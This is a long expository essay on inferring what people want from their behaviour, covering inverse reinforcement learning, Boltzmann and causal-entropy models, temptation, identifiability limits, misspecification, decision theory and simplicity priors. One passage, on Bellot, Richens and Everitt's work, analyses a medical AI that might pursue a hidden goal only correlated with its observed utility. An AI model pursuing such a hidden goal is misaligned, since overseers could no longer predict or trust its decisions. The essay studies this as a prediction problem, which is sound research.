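Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on satellite-tracking data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They learned the weights for 22 features from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. The route the path model rated most likely matched 78.8% of the distance driven on average, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The path model also gave the actual routes nearly three times the probability that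 the step-by-step model did. Nobody asked the drivers what they wanted, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the path model predicted better because it described their wants more accurately.

The 2008 model is exact only in a world without chance. With chance involved, an agent picks its actions but not the outcomes, and Ziebart later replaced the path formula with one based on "causal entropy". The agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its own choices random:

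E[ Σ_t γ^t × (R_t + α × H_t) ]

Here R_t is the reward at step t, H_t is the entropy (unpredictability) of the agent's choice at that step, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. The solution is again a Boltzmann rule, with 1/α in place of β, but its "soft" values are higher for positions that leave several good options open. At the driver's first fork, with α = 1 and no discounting, the branch that leads to two equally good routes gets a bonus of ln 2. She therefore takes that branch two-thirds of the time and each route a third of the time, as in the path model.

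Maximum causal entropy was the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning by 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022) in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest how it might fit people of limited ability. If one train goes direct and another route is slightly faster as long as you make several connections, an ideal planner may take the faster route, while someone who expects to slip up takes the direct train. They add that most algorithms in the field assume perfect optimality, Boltzmann choice or causal entropy, and that all three are far simpler than human psychology.

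### Temptation and false belief

These models all treat mistakes as noise, equally likely in any direction if the stakes are equal. But a smoker who wants to quit and smokes every day isn't making random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this smoker as an example of how a model could predict someone's behaviour very well but get her values wrong.

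They keep the Boltzmann rule and change what goes into it. In their model an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes she takes the $100. In symbols,

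EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU_{d+1}(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the agent's next action as the agent itself foresees it. A naive agent thinks its later self will discount from today's point of view. A sophisticated agent knows that its later self will start again from d = 0.

Alice, who is naive, sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. The formula produces this if, for example, k = 1, the doughnut has a value of 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and the café meal has a value of 0 on arrival and 12 one step later. Without discounting, the meal is worth 12 and the doughnut 4. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five. The doughnut is then worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the meal 12/7 = 1.7, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the shop and three from the café, the doughnut is worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and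 the meal 12/5 = 2.4, so she goes into the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would stop for a doughnut, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Agents in this model can also be wrong about the world. Someone who takes the same long route as Beth might instead be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. The method therefore uses a sequence of actions and a map to jointly infer the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience k and consistency, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount.

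Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. When 120 subjects knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and usually went to the café, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two walks. Two other groups, of 31 and 40, saw a walk without that background and wrote their own explanations, mostly about false beliefs and simple preferences. In each case, the model ranked the same three explanations highest as the subjects did. In a third experiment, 50 subjects saw an agent go to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the subjects agreed. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts.

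The first two experiments support the approach better than the third. The 54% in the third experiment had a margin of error of seven points, so the range includes an even split, and the share of people who give an answer is not the probability that it is true. The third experiment does show that many people don't simply count choices. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement with human judges is a provisional standard, since people can be wrong about each other.

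### Recent tests of the Boltzmann rule

Later researchers have mostly kept the Boltzmann rule and studied whether people reason with something like it, whether computers can apply it in larger settings, and what it leaves out.

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) tested whether people predict each other by Bayesian inference over utility functions, an account they call the Utility Bayesian Model. In its simplest version, an agent's utility is one weight times its own payoff plus another weight times the other player's. A utilitarian agent has weights (1, 1), a selfish one (1, 0), a competitive one (1, −1) and a "masochistic" one (−1, 0). With β = 1, the probability that a Boltzmann chooser gives up 2 points so that the other player gains 4 is 0.88 if the chooser is utilitarian and 0.12 if it is selfish. The probability is also 0.88 if the chooser is masochistic,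 because it prefers to lose points. To distinguish the utilitarian agent from the masochistic one, the observer needs to see another choice, such as one where both players gain.

In the experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled agents of these types and made 160 predictions each about what the agents would do next. Stanley and colleagues scored each model by a loss, the sum of −ln p over the predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's answer. Their Bayesian model had a loss of 5,811, while the best of more than 15,000 models that sorted agents into a handful of types had a loss of about 8,470. This means the Bayesian model typically gave the participant's answer a probability of 65%, compared with 53% for the best type-based model. So people seem to place others on a continuous scale of motives. Models that lacked either memory or new evidence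 had losses above 10,000, but a permanent 50–50 guess would have had a loss of about 9,200, so the Bayesian model's advantage over them is less impressive than it looks.

In a second experiment, 73 students chose payoffs for each other and predicted each other's choices. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate utility functions, built by switching features such as envy, guilt and diminishing returns on or off. They needed so many because a model can attribute choices only to motives included in its utility functions. For example, if two players split a fixed sum and the richer one gives up a point, this both benefits the other player and narrows the gap between them. If the utility function has no term for generosity, the model will attribute the gift to a dislike of inequality. The function they selected has seven parameters. By its estimates, most people put some positive weight on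 a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own.

Computation has been the main obstacle to using Bayesian methods outside toy problems. To score one candidate reward function, a program normally has to work out the best possible behaviour under it, and then start again for the next candidate. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by inferring the values Q* and working backwards to the reward:

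R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × E[ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

This takes one step, whereas the forward calculation takes many. The method represents the posterior with an adjustable bell-shaped distribution and trains a neural network to fit it. On 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five moves each, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of squares. The figure for an earlier fast method was 52%, which means it was badly overconfident. The newer method was also the first Bayesian method to learn from raw screen images, and it scored 19.7 on the Atari game Pong, compared with 20.0 for a leading method that doesn't estimate uncertainty.

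The demonstrators on the grids and in the Atari games were programs that chose by the Boltzmann rule, so the intervals are reliable for an agent that behaves as the likelihood assumes. A faster calculation doesn't make that assumption true of people, and a wrong assumption can badly distort the inferred reward.

One way in which it is false of people is that they don't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee, who carefully keeps the cup away from a laptop but forgets about the distance to a bystander. With a single β for everything, the robot would conclude that bystanders don't matter to her. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. When the person compares two movements A and B,

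P(A) ∝ exp( Σ_l β_l × w_l × φ_l(A) )

where φ_l is the amount of feature l in the movement, w_l is how much she cares about it, and β_l is how much attention she pays it. A feature with β_l = 0 has no influence on her answer, so her answer is no evidence about it.

The robot then asks about the features she neglected and tells her which ones to look at. Suppose option A keeps the cup further from the bystander, option B keeps it further from the laptop, and she picks A. If she was weighing both features, her choice suggests that she cares more about the bystander. If she was looking only at the bystander, as instructed, it suggests only that she cares about the bystander at all. In simulation, starting from what the robot knew about which features the person had neglected improved on standard questioning by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. The simulated people followed the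 instruction perfectly, which real people may not. However, a user study also found that the informed starting point and the explanations each helped, and helped more together.

### From a record of acts to a physical structure

We can now try to fill in Oesterheld's likelihood. Write V(str, u) for how good the chooser expects the world's history to be, by the standard of u, if it picks str. The Boltzmann rule then gives

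P(str@i | u) = exp(β × V(str, u)) / Σ_x exp(β × V(x, u))

where x runs over every structure that could occupy the space. The chooser picks the whole structure at once, as Ziebart's drivers pick a whole route, so the order of the cells doesn't matter.

The choice of β matters more when there are many options. Suppose one of the 2^100 patterns on the ten-by-ten patch achieves u perfectly, for a value of 1, and all the others achieve nothing. At β = 1, the chooser picks that pattern only about 2.7 times as often as an indifferent chooser would. At β = 69, it picks it nearly half the time, which is more than 10^29 times as often as an indifferent chooser would. The choice of β therefore determines whether a perfectly suited structure is weak or overwhelming evidence of a goal, whereas doubling β for the tea drinker only moved the posterior from 0.88 to 0.98. We could also estimate the tea drinker's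 β by watching more breakfasts, but we have no similar choices to observe for the chooser of structures.

A person's structure has an advantage over a record of her acts as evidence of what she wants, because it can be used even if she is asleep or has never faced the relevant choice. Her brain still contains whatever would have made her choose. But Oesterheld's definition considers each time step separately, so the tea she drank on Tuesday affects what can be inferred from her structure on Friday only through the traces it left in her body. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, by contrast, the posterior becomes more concentrated with every cup of tea.

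V also depends on what the chooser knows. The walker heading for noodles doesn't know that the shop is closed. A chooser who wanted her to have noodles and knew everything about the town would not pick a brain that walks her to a locked door. Her actual brain would therefore get a low likelihood under the goal of eating noodles, and the definition would tend to imply that she doesn't want any. Evans and colleagues deal with such cases by giving the agent beliefs of its own. In Oesterheld's definition, the chooser selects the person, so her beliefs are part of the chosen structure. The knowledge that matters is the chooser's, which Oesterheld doesn't specify.

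His utility functions are also much more general than reward functions. Any reward function can be turned into a utility function over whole histories, but a utility function over histories often can't be turned into a reward function. For example, someone may want to see Venice exactly once. If each day in Venice earns a reward, so does a second visit, unless the description of the present state includes a record of past visits. Skalse and Abate mention natural preferences that no reward function can express at all. The drawback of this generality is that the chooser now cares about the past as well as the future, and theories of rational choice differ on how to treat the past.

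### The chooser's decision theory

In a Markov decision process this disagreement has no effect. The current state contains everything relevant, the action affects only what comes next, and the transition probabilities describe both what the action causes and what it is evidence for. In Oesterheld's world the structure at step i is connected to earlier events as well, so evidential and causal decision theorists would calculate V differently:

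Evidential: V(str, u) = Σ_h P(h | str@i) × u(h)

Causal: V(str, u) = Σ_h P(h | do(str@i)) × u(h)

P(h | str@i) is the ordinary probability of a history h given that str exists at step i, while "do" means that someone places str there without changing anything earlier.

The evidential and causal calculations can give very different results in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and has already either filled the closed box or left it empty. Only two brains could occupy the space, one disposed to take just the closed box and one disposed to take both. The goal u is money, measured in thousands of dollars, and β = 1. On the evidential calculation, the one-box brain is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and the two-box brain 0.01 × 1,000 + 1 = 11, so a chooser who wants money is practically certain to pick the one-box brain. On the causal calculation, the choice of brain doesn't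 affect what is in the closed box, so the two-box brain is worth exactly 1 more, and the chooser picks it with probability 0.73.

Now compare the hypothesis that a brain's goal is money with the hypothesis that it wants nothing, at equal priors, where an indifferent chooser picks each brain half the time. These are the posterior probabilities that the goal is money:

| Observed brain | Evidential chooser | Causal chooser |
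|---|---|---|
| Takes only the closed box | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Takes both boxes | almost 0 | 0.59 |

If a woman takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because she wants as much money as possible, a model that assumes she follows evidential decision theory would wrongly imply that she has no interest in money.

The causal version also has an odd result. The posterior probability that a one-boxer wants money would fall from 0.67 just before the predictor's visit to 0.35 just after it, even if nothing in her brain had changed. This is because, if the chooser installs the brain before the predictor examines it, choosing the one-box brain causes the box to be full, so both theories favour that brain.

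Nobody meets such predictors, but the same difference arises wherever a structure carries traces of the past, because u covers the entire history. A widow remembers her husband's death and wishes that he had lived. An evidential chooser who wanted him to have lived would avoid a brain with that memory, because brains without it are more common in histories where he survived. Her actual brain would then be a poor choice, so her grief would count as evidence that she didn't care whether he lived. A causal chooser would see that removing the memory does nothing for the husband. An evidentialist can reply that a chooser who already knows about the death learns nothing from the memory. That seems a good reply, but it works only if we specify what the chooser knows.

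Researchers who study taxi drivers can avoid this dispute because they only need to describe how drivers actually choose, and they can test that description on later trips. Oesterheld's chooser is imaginary, so it has no behaviour to describe, and only a standard of rationality can determine what it would do.

A compromise would be to treat the decision theory as another unknown, as Evans and colleagues do with naivety. If the chooser is equally likely to follow causal or evidential decision theory, the posterior for money is 0.56 for the one-boxer and 0.42 for the two-boxer. These figures are less extreme, but they depend on the equal split, which we could not test by observation.

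## What behaviour cannot reveal, and what a wrong model does

Suppose we could watch the tea drinker forever and learn the exact probability of everything she does in every situation she meets. Even if our behavioural model were exactly right, with a known β, we still might not be able to work out what she wants, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. Researchers then call the reward function partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

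### Two kinds of ambiguity

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. The first is that some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For a perfect optimiser, this happens if we add a constant to all the rewards or multiply them all by a positive number. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. That is fair for one agent, but the choice of Ann and Ben's honeymoon depended on how this ambiguity was resolved. The second reason is that some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment we watched, but to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental, and we can remove it by watching the agent in more environments.

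An observer who can put the agent into any environment needs few of them to estimate its reward function closely. For a reward function over d states, Amin and Singh's algorithm gets within an error of ε using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε), so halving the error adds a fixed number of environments. In a simple maze, the algorithm clearly outperformed methods that used a single environment. Similarly, each lottery Ann accepts or refuses can halve the range in which u(sea) might lie, so ten can locate it to within a thousandth.

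Nobody can rearrange a person's world like this, and before 2017 researchers had seldom tried it even with simulated agents. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work inferred rewards from one fixed environment. So we need to know what we can't infer about a person's wants from their behaviour in a single environment.

### Moving rewards around

One way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and set

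R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. This works like a loan. On arriving in s′ the agent receives γ × Φ(s′), and on leaving it one step later it pays back Φ(s′). Because the agent discounts by γ, the two payments cancel exactly.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, which we can recast as a commute. Carla goes from home to the office, either directly or via a café. Her discount factor is 0.9, and Φ is 20 at the café and 0 elsewhere.

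| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 2 | 20 |
| Café to office | 4 | −16 |

The café route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 under R₁ and 20 + 0.9 × (−16) = 5.6 under R₂. The direct route is worth 5 under both. Under either reward function, Carla always goes to the café if she is a perfect optimiser, and goes there on 65% of mornings if she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. We therefore cannot tell from her route whether she mildly enjoys both parts of the walk or loves arriving at the café and dreads leaving it for work.

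*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general reason. In these models, choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, and shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where rewards can also differ freely on events with probability zero.

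We can sometimes reduce the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward, though the restriction might be false. Suppose Carla's reward depends only on where she is, and not on what she does there. Her choice at home would then show how much more she likes a moment in the café than a moment in the office, but not how much she likes being at home, since in this example she never goes back. The lecture note gives the exact condition under which such a restriction leaves only an additive constant unknown. The condition depends on how the states are connected.

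A second kind of change needs an element of chance. Nina can stay at home, for a reward of 4, or board a mystery coach that goes to the beach or to the hills with equal probability. Under one reward function, the beach is worth 10 and the hills 0. Under another, the beach is worth 0 and the hills 10. The coach has an expected reward of 5 under both, so she boards it equally often. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. It covers every case in which

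E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a

where the average runs over the states s′ that might follow. The reward for a transition that never happens can therefore be anything at all.

### What each model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which reward functions share a policy under each of the three standard models, assuming that we know the parameters.

| Behavioural model | Changes that leave behaviour the same | Do we learn the best policy? | Do we learn the ranking of all policies? |
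|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | Any that keep the same actions best | Yes | Almost never |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns apply only to the environment in which we watched the agent. Perfect optimisers reveal less because they never make mistakes. If Ann always picks the mountains from a menu of mountains, sea and home, we can't tell which of the other two she prefers. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she will occasionally pick the others, and will pick the sea more often than home if she prefers it. Even the "yes" for perfect optimisers requires that we see every action they consider best, because someone who always takes the left of two equally good paths looks just like someone who prefers the left one.

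Shaping and redistribution are harmless for a robot that will act on Nina's behalf in the same environment, because neither changes which policy is better on average. But they can change the measure of her welfare, because Oesterheld's formula applies u to the history that actually happens. Although Nina's two reward functions rank her policies identically, if the coach takes her to the hills, one gives the trip 0 and the other gives it 10.

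Shaping is less harmful in this respect. It changes a history's total reward by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it can't change the ranking of histories that start in the same state. For each of Carla's possible mornings, her two reward functions give the same total. Skalse and Abate prove that only shaping and positive rescaling preserve an agent's preferences over all lotteries between histories with a common start, so redistribution can change those preferences.

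### New environments

Changes that cancel in one environment need not cancel in another. If the coach company starts a direct service to the beach, Nina's two reward functions predict opposite reactions. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves as intended, the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

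Changing the discount factor has a similar effect on shaping. Along Carla's café route, R₂ gives 18 more than R₁ at the first step and 20 less at the second, and these differences cancel only when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the route is worth 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8 under R₁ but 20 + 0.95 × (−16) = 4.8 under R₂. If R₂ is correct, she should now go straight to the office.

Skalse and Abate measure such differences by removing shaping and redistribution from both reward functions, rescaling the results to the same length and halving the distance between them. This measure is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. If the transition probabilities change at all, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour will differ in the new environment by 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long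 as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

These are worst cases. If Carla's discount factor rises only from 0.9 to 0.901, a shaped reward function can still reverse her choice, but only if it assigns a reward of about 546 or more to entering the café and −600 or less to leaving it. Few people would find those rewards plausible. But we can't reject the function on the basis of her behaviour, because it fits her behaviour as well as R₁ does.

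### When the model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the behavioural model is correct. For people, the standard ones are not: Skalse and Abate cite work that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from them. Let f be the model we assume and g the rule the person really follows, each turning a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, we end up with a reward function R_H for which

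f(R_H) = g(R*)

where R* is the person's true reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when R_H is guaranteed to be equivalent to R*, which can mean either that they rank all policies alike or only that they have the same best policies. First, f must be informative enough to guarantee this when it is correct. Second, g must be the same as applying f after replacing R* with an equivalent reward function. So the person may differ from the model's ideal agent only in ways that a harmless change of reward would also have produced.

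An error in β meets this condition. If the tea drinker's real β is 2 and we assume 1, we infer that every difference in her utilities is twice its true size, but we get her ranking right. For learning the ranking of all policies, a wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates, and a wrong weight α on the entropy bonus is the only error the causal-entropy model tolerates. Both results allow only a single wrong number for the whole reward function. They don't allow a β that varies between situations, as it would for someone who concentrates at work and shops carelessly.

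If we want only the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for a much wider range of behaviour, as long as the person follows a rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day doesn't meet this condition. A causal-entropy driver may not either, because they might favour a fork leading to two good routes over a single route that is slightly better.

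The perfect-optimiser model is not robust to any error, because a model can be wrong without harm only if the behaviour it predicts depends on some feature of the reward that we don't care about. The Boltzmann model's predictions depend on the size of the rewards, so a wrong β changes only the inferred size. A perfect optimiser's behaviour depends only on which actions are best, so any misreading changes our conclusion about them, which is what we wanted to know.

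Errors about the discount factor or the environment are much more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if either is even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the error in the inferred reward, measured on the scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose that R₂ is Carla's true reward function and her discount factor is 0.95, so she goes straight to the office. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect optimisation will reject R₂, because under those assumptions it implies that she would stop at the café. This matters in practice because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

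Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time is hard to distinguish from someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, although they have opposite preferences. This mistake seems to do little harm by itself, because a person so close to indifference loses little if we get her preference wrong. It becomes worrying if we stretch everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them up. Ignoring reward functions with small values doesn't avoid the problem either, because shaping can add large rewards that cancel out and leave the preference just as small.

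These theorems show what can go wrong but give little indication of how often it does. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the true one is included. They also describe experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, but it would be hard to prove that an improved model is good enough. We also can't simply learn the model from the same behaviour, because that adds an ambiguity between what people want and how they err.

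### Predicting an agent that we know well

Even if we know what an agent wants, we may not be able to predict from its past behaviour what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that maximises a utility we can observe. We can't observe its world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that these beliefs correctly predict the effects of every decision in the environment where we watched the system.

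In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to make as many patients as possible well. Two fifths of the patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these, and treatment 0 for half of them. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. The AI might not choose treatment 1 for them, because the other three fifths may respond differently from patients whose blood pressure was already good, and the data don't show how. In one world model that fits all the data, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In another that also fits, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

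We can calculate how far apart such models can be. At worst, treatment 1 works only for the 40% we have already seen it help. At best, treatment 0 works for the 20% we have seen it help and all of the remaining 60%, or 80% in total. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 40 percentage points. The opposite extremes are 100% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, so the AI may also believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 points. We can rule out a decision only if it is worse than some alternative even under the assumptions most favourable to it. That is more likely if the new condition was already common in the old environment.

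Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds become tighter if we have watched the AI in several environments, much as Amin and Singh found for rewards. If the AI learns only that something about the environment has changed, and we have no idea how it interprets the change, we can't rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the AI pursues a hidden goal that only correlates with the utility we observe. Suppose its goal is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient gets well. The guaranteed limit on how much worse it might consider each treatment then rises from 0.4 to 0.64 for treatment 1, and from 0.8 to 0.82 for treatment 0. If we know of no connection between the hidden goal and the observed utility, both limits are 1, the same as if we knew nothing.

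Skalse and Abate assume that we know the agent's beliefs about the world and ask what we can learn about its reward. Bellot and colleagues mostly do the reverse. We usually know neither for certain about real people, such as the walker who was heading for a closed noodle shop.

### Odds that never move

Bayes' theorem shows what happens to these ambiguities in a definition of welfare. For two utility functions and any evidence D,

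P(u₁ | D) / P(u₂ | D) = [P(D | u₁) / P(D | u₂)] × [P(u₁) / P(u₂)]

If u₁ and u₂ predict the same behaviour, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. Suppose we start out thinking Nina is three times as likely to love the beach as the hills. After ten thousand coach trips, the odds are still three to one. Her expected welfare is then 7.5 for a trip that ends at the beach and 2.5 for one that ends in the hills, and the whole difference comes from our prior. With even odds, both trips would score 5, as if she had no preference between the two places.

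An observer who began with odds of one to three would still disagree with us about Nina's holidays however many times we both watched her take the coach. So we can't defend subjective priors here with the common argument that observers who start with different opinions will come to agree as evidence accumulates.

Oesterheld's definition uses her whole physical structure as evidence, which could help because we might find that her brain disposes her to take the direct service to the beach as soon as there is one. But in the Boltzmann version of his likelihood, a utility function u matters only through V(str, u), the value that the imaginary chooser expects from each structure. If we add to u a function of histories whose expected value is the same whichever structure the chooser picks, every V changes by the same amount and the likelihoods stay the same.

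If the chooser follows causal decision theory, any function of the past qualifies, because placing a structure at step i doesn't change anything earlier. The widow's brain is then equally likely whether she wishes her husband had lived longer or had died sooner, so only the prior can favour the first wish.

The problem extends beyond regrets. In Oesterheld's deterministic worlds, the starting state fixes the whole history, so any two different histories that obey the rule have different starting states. Given any utility function that ranks one of these histories higher, we can add a function of the starting state to get a new utility function that ranks the other higher. With a causal chooser, every structure has the same likelihood under both utility functions, so the evidence can't settle which of the two histories is better for anyone.

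An evidential chooser removes some of this freedom, because different structures are then evidence of different starting states. But a patch of ten cells by ten gives only 2^100 values of V, one for each pattern, while an infinite grid has infinitely many possible histories. So infinitely many utility functions still share the same likelihoods, and only the prior determines how the weight is divided among them.

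## Choosing a prior over utility functions

Nina's coach trips can never show whether she prefers the beach or the hills, so her expected welfare in each place depends on the prior, P(u). Oesterheld wants this prior to express the "intrinsic plausibility" of a goal. By this he means that it should give almost no probability to a goal like moving a glass at one exact minute, as the dinner host did, not that it should rule out evil or banal goals.

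A host could estimate how often guests leave the table to get water by asking a hundred of them why they got up. Oesterheld points out that P(u), the prior probability of a utility function u, cannot be measured this way, as the results of rolling a die can. To count how often structures have the goal u, we would already need to know the goals of many structures, and on his view there are no "true intentions" to know. We therefore have to choose the prior, and he suggests choosing it by simplicity.

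### Simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a two-line program can print them. A million coin flips usually have a complexity of about a million, because no program is much shorter than the list itself. The Solomonoff prior turns these lengths into probabilities. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines it, the prior of a string x is

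P(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A string gets a higher prior if its programs are shorter or if it has more of them. The shortest program usually contributes a large part of the sum, so each extra bit roughly halves the prior.

A program for a utility function reads a history and calculates a number. Since a history never ends, the program can only get closer to the right number as it reads further. This excludes some natural goals, such as one that assigns utility 1 if humanity survives forever and 0 otherwise. After any number of years of survival, the utility could still turn out to be 0, so no program can approximate it, and the goal gets a prior of 0. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept a similar limit for idealised agents,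 because there is often no best policy for bringing about something that can be determined only from the whole infinite future. The limit also helps Oesterheld, whose welfare sum can converge only if all but countably many of the uncountably many utility functions have zero weight. Only countably many utility functions are computable, so a prior restricted to them meets this condition.

He uses this prior because a utility function serves as a hypothesis in his formula, explaining why a structure is the way it is. Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. The Solomonoff prior is a well-known way to make that rule exact.

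### What a bit costs

Suppose the shortest program for one goal is 20 bits (two and a half characters of ordinary text) longer than the shortest program for another. The first goal then starts at odds of 1 to 2^20, or about one to a million, relative to the second.

The tea drinker's breakfasts show how much evidence it takes to overturn this. Suppose tea has 1 more unit of utility than coffee under the longer goal, and 1 less under the shorter goal. At β = 1, each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the longer goal by 0.73 / 0.27, or e (about 2.72), and each cup of coffee divides them by the same amount. Once she has chosen 14 more cups of tea than coffee, the odds have risen by a factor of e^14, about 1.2 million, which is enough to put the longer goal ahead. Each extra bit of length takes ln 2, or about 0.69, net choices to overcome at β = 1, and half as many at β = 2. So if we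 can watch someone for a few weeks, a moderate preference for simplicity has little effect on what we infer about the wants she acts on.

The same arithmetic applies to goals tailored to fit the observed behavior. Describing the goal of having one particular random pattern on a ten-by-ten patch takes 100 bits for the cells, plus some more to specify the patch and time step. If β is high enough that a chooser with this goal nearly always picks the pattern, the likelihood is about 2^100 times what it would be under indifference. The prior's penalty for the first 100 bits cancels that advantage, and its penalty for the extra bits makes indifference more probable.

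This works only if the pattern has no shorter description. Oesterheld's worlds are deterministic, so if the rule and the starting state are simple, a short program can specify even an enormous structure by running the world to step i and reading off the cells in a certain region. The program's length hardly grows with the size of the region. For a patch of 100 by 100 cells, the made-to-measure goal could gain up to 10,000 bits in likelihood and lose perhaps a few hundred in the prior. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns of the same problem in attempts to specify a person mathematically. If the universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will mostly consist of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the person in particular.

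### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are green" is shorter than "all emeralds are grue" in a language with "green" and "blue" as basic terms, but a language with other basic terms can reverse the order. Likewise, a language could have a one-letter command for the wish to move a glass at 8.14 but require a long definition for thirst.

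Such differences are limited, because a program in any language will run in any other if we add an interpreter of fixed length. But the limit can be large. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Long programs don't become ten times as long, because Python's exec command runs any text placed in quotation marks. Typing each letter of exec ten times, plus the brackets and quotation marks, takes 44 characters, or about 350 bits. An overhead that all goals share doesn't affect their odds. But if a change of language alters the difference in length between two goals by up to c bits, it changes their prior odds by a factor of up to 2^c. At c = 20, this can account for the whole million-to-one advantage we just calculated.

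Nobody has a principled way to pick the language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice as a big open question with no answer in sight. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run, since the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. That is a decent reply for an astronomer, but it helps Oesterheld much less, because his only evidence about a structure is the structure itself, and that evidence doesn't accumulate. People can also agree on every prediction and still disagree about welfare, as Nina's coach trips showed.

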